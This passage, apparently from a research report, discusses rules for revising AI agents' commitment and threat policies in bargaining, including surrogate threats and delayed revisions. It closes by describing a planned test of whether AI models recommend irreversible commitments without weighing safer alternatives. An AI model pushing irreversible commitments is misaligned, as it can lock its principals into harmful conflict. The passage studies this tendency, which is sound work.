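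The code can limit the exploitation by restricting which revisions the owner can make. In the running example, it could let the owner replace the response only with one that still reduces the other side's payoff by 40. The owner could then adopt a response that reduced its own payoff by 10 instead of 30, and a violator would gain nothing by pressing for the change. A surrogate threat does the other side no real harm, so adopting one would need an exception, which the code should allow only after checking that the other side's agent has the surrogate goal.

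Revisions could also take effect only after a delay, such as 30 days, so that they never apply to a response already under way. This would let an owner learn from each false alarm before the next and give an adversary time to inspect the new policy. But an owner who noticed a flaw during a crisis would have to let the system follow the old policy.

The Center plans to test whether current AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It also warns that correcting this tendency could teach a model to put off every commitment, including those that make conflict less harmful.
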